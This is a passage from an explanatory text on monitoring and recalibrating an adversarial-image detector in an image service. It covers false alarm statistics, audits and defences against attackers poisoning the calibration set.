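If the false alarm rate rose to 0.1095%, the count would pass this limit only about half the time. The rate has to reach about 0.114%, a 14% increase, for a 90% chance of a warning within one day. Weekly totals can reveal an increase of about 5% but take longer.

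Repeated pictures make small changes in the number of alarms harder to notice. If every picture that causes an alarm appears ten times, the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 32 to 100, and the smallest increase that can be reliably detected within a day is about 45%. The service should therefore estimate the variation from its own past counts.

Counting alarms by source can reveal problems that don't show in the total. Suppose a new app version supplies 1% of images and has ten times the usual false alarm rate. It adds 90 alarms, bringing the expected total to 1,090, just below the warning limit. But that version's own count rises from 10 to 100, which is easy to notice. With many sources, some will cross their limits by chance, so the service needs stricter limits or confirmation from a second day's count.

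An unusually low count of flagged pictures also deserves attention, because an update that smooths pictures might lower every score, including those of attacks. A sudden rise may be a real attack campaign rather than drift, so reviewers should look at the flagged pictures before anyone changes the threshold.

Random audits rarely find missed attacks. If one image in 100,000 is an attack and the detector misses 20% of them, a team that reviews 1,000 unflagged images a day will find a missed attack about every 500 days. Audits can still reveal a large, unexpected campaign. Testing the detector on known attacks is a faster check. If it normally catches 180 of 200 and one day catches only 160, something has almost certainly changed. But this test doesn't measure how well the detector catches unfamiliar attacks.

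### Recalibrating safely

The team should check the detector before releasing a change of camera, app, image library or classifier, and recalibrate it if scores have moved. To recalibrate, the team can collect fresh images from the affected source, set a threshold by the same rule as before, and repeat its attack tests at the new threshold. Until it has enough images, it can send flagged images from that source to review instead of refusing them. A new classifier may also require retraining the detector, because the classifier's internal features will have changed.

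Attackers may try to raise the threshold by uploading harmless-looking pictures that score highly. With 50,000 calibration images and a 0.1% target, the threshold rule leaves 38 images above the threshold. If an attacker supplies the 38 highest scores, the threshold rises to the highest score among the ordinary images. If the service draws its calibration images from a month's 30 million uploads, it samples one in 600. The attacker would then need about 22,800 uploads, or 760 a day, to expect 38 in the sample.

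Several precautions make this harder, besides the random sampling and human review that calibration images need anyway. The service can take at most one calibration image per account and favour long-established accounts. The team should also keep an older reference set that nobody can add to, and require a person's approval for any large change. The threshold should never rise automatically when alarms increase, because an attacker can cause the increase deliberately.

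Removing all flagged images from the calibration set raises the false alarm rate with each recalibration. If the detector flags 0.1% of ordinary images and the team discards them, a new threshold that flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 0.2% of all ordinary images. After ten rounds, the false alarm rate would be about 1%.

### Evidence from working services

Outside researchers tested Falcon on six commercial image services, so their results don't show which detectors those companies run. Facebook has described a related system for finding copies of known images, which helps it identify misinformation. According to *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021), the system compares billions of images a day with a database of hundreds of millions. Most uploads match nothing in the database, and false alarms grow so quickly at this scale that Facebook can practically act only on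 high-confidence matches.
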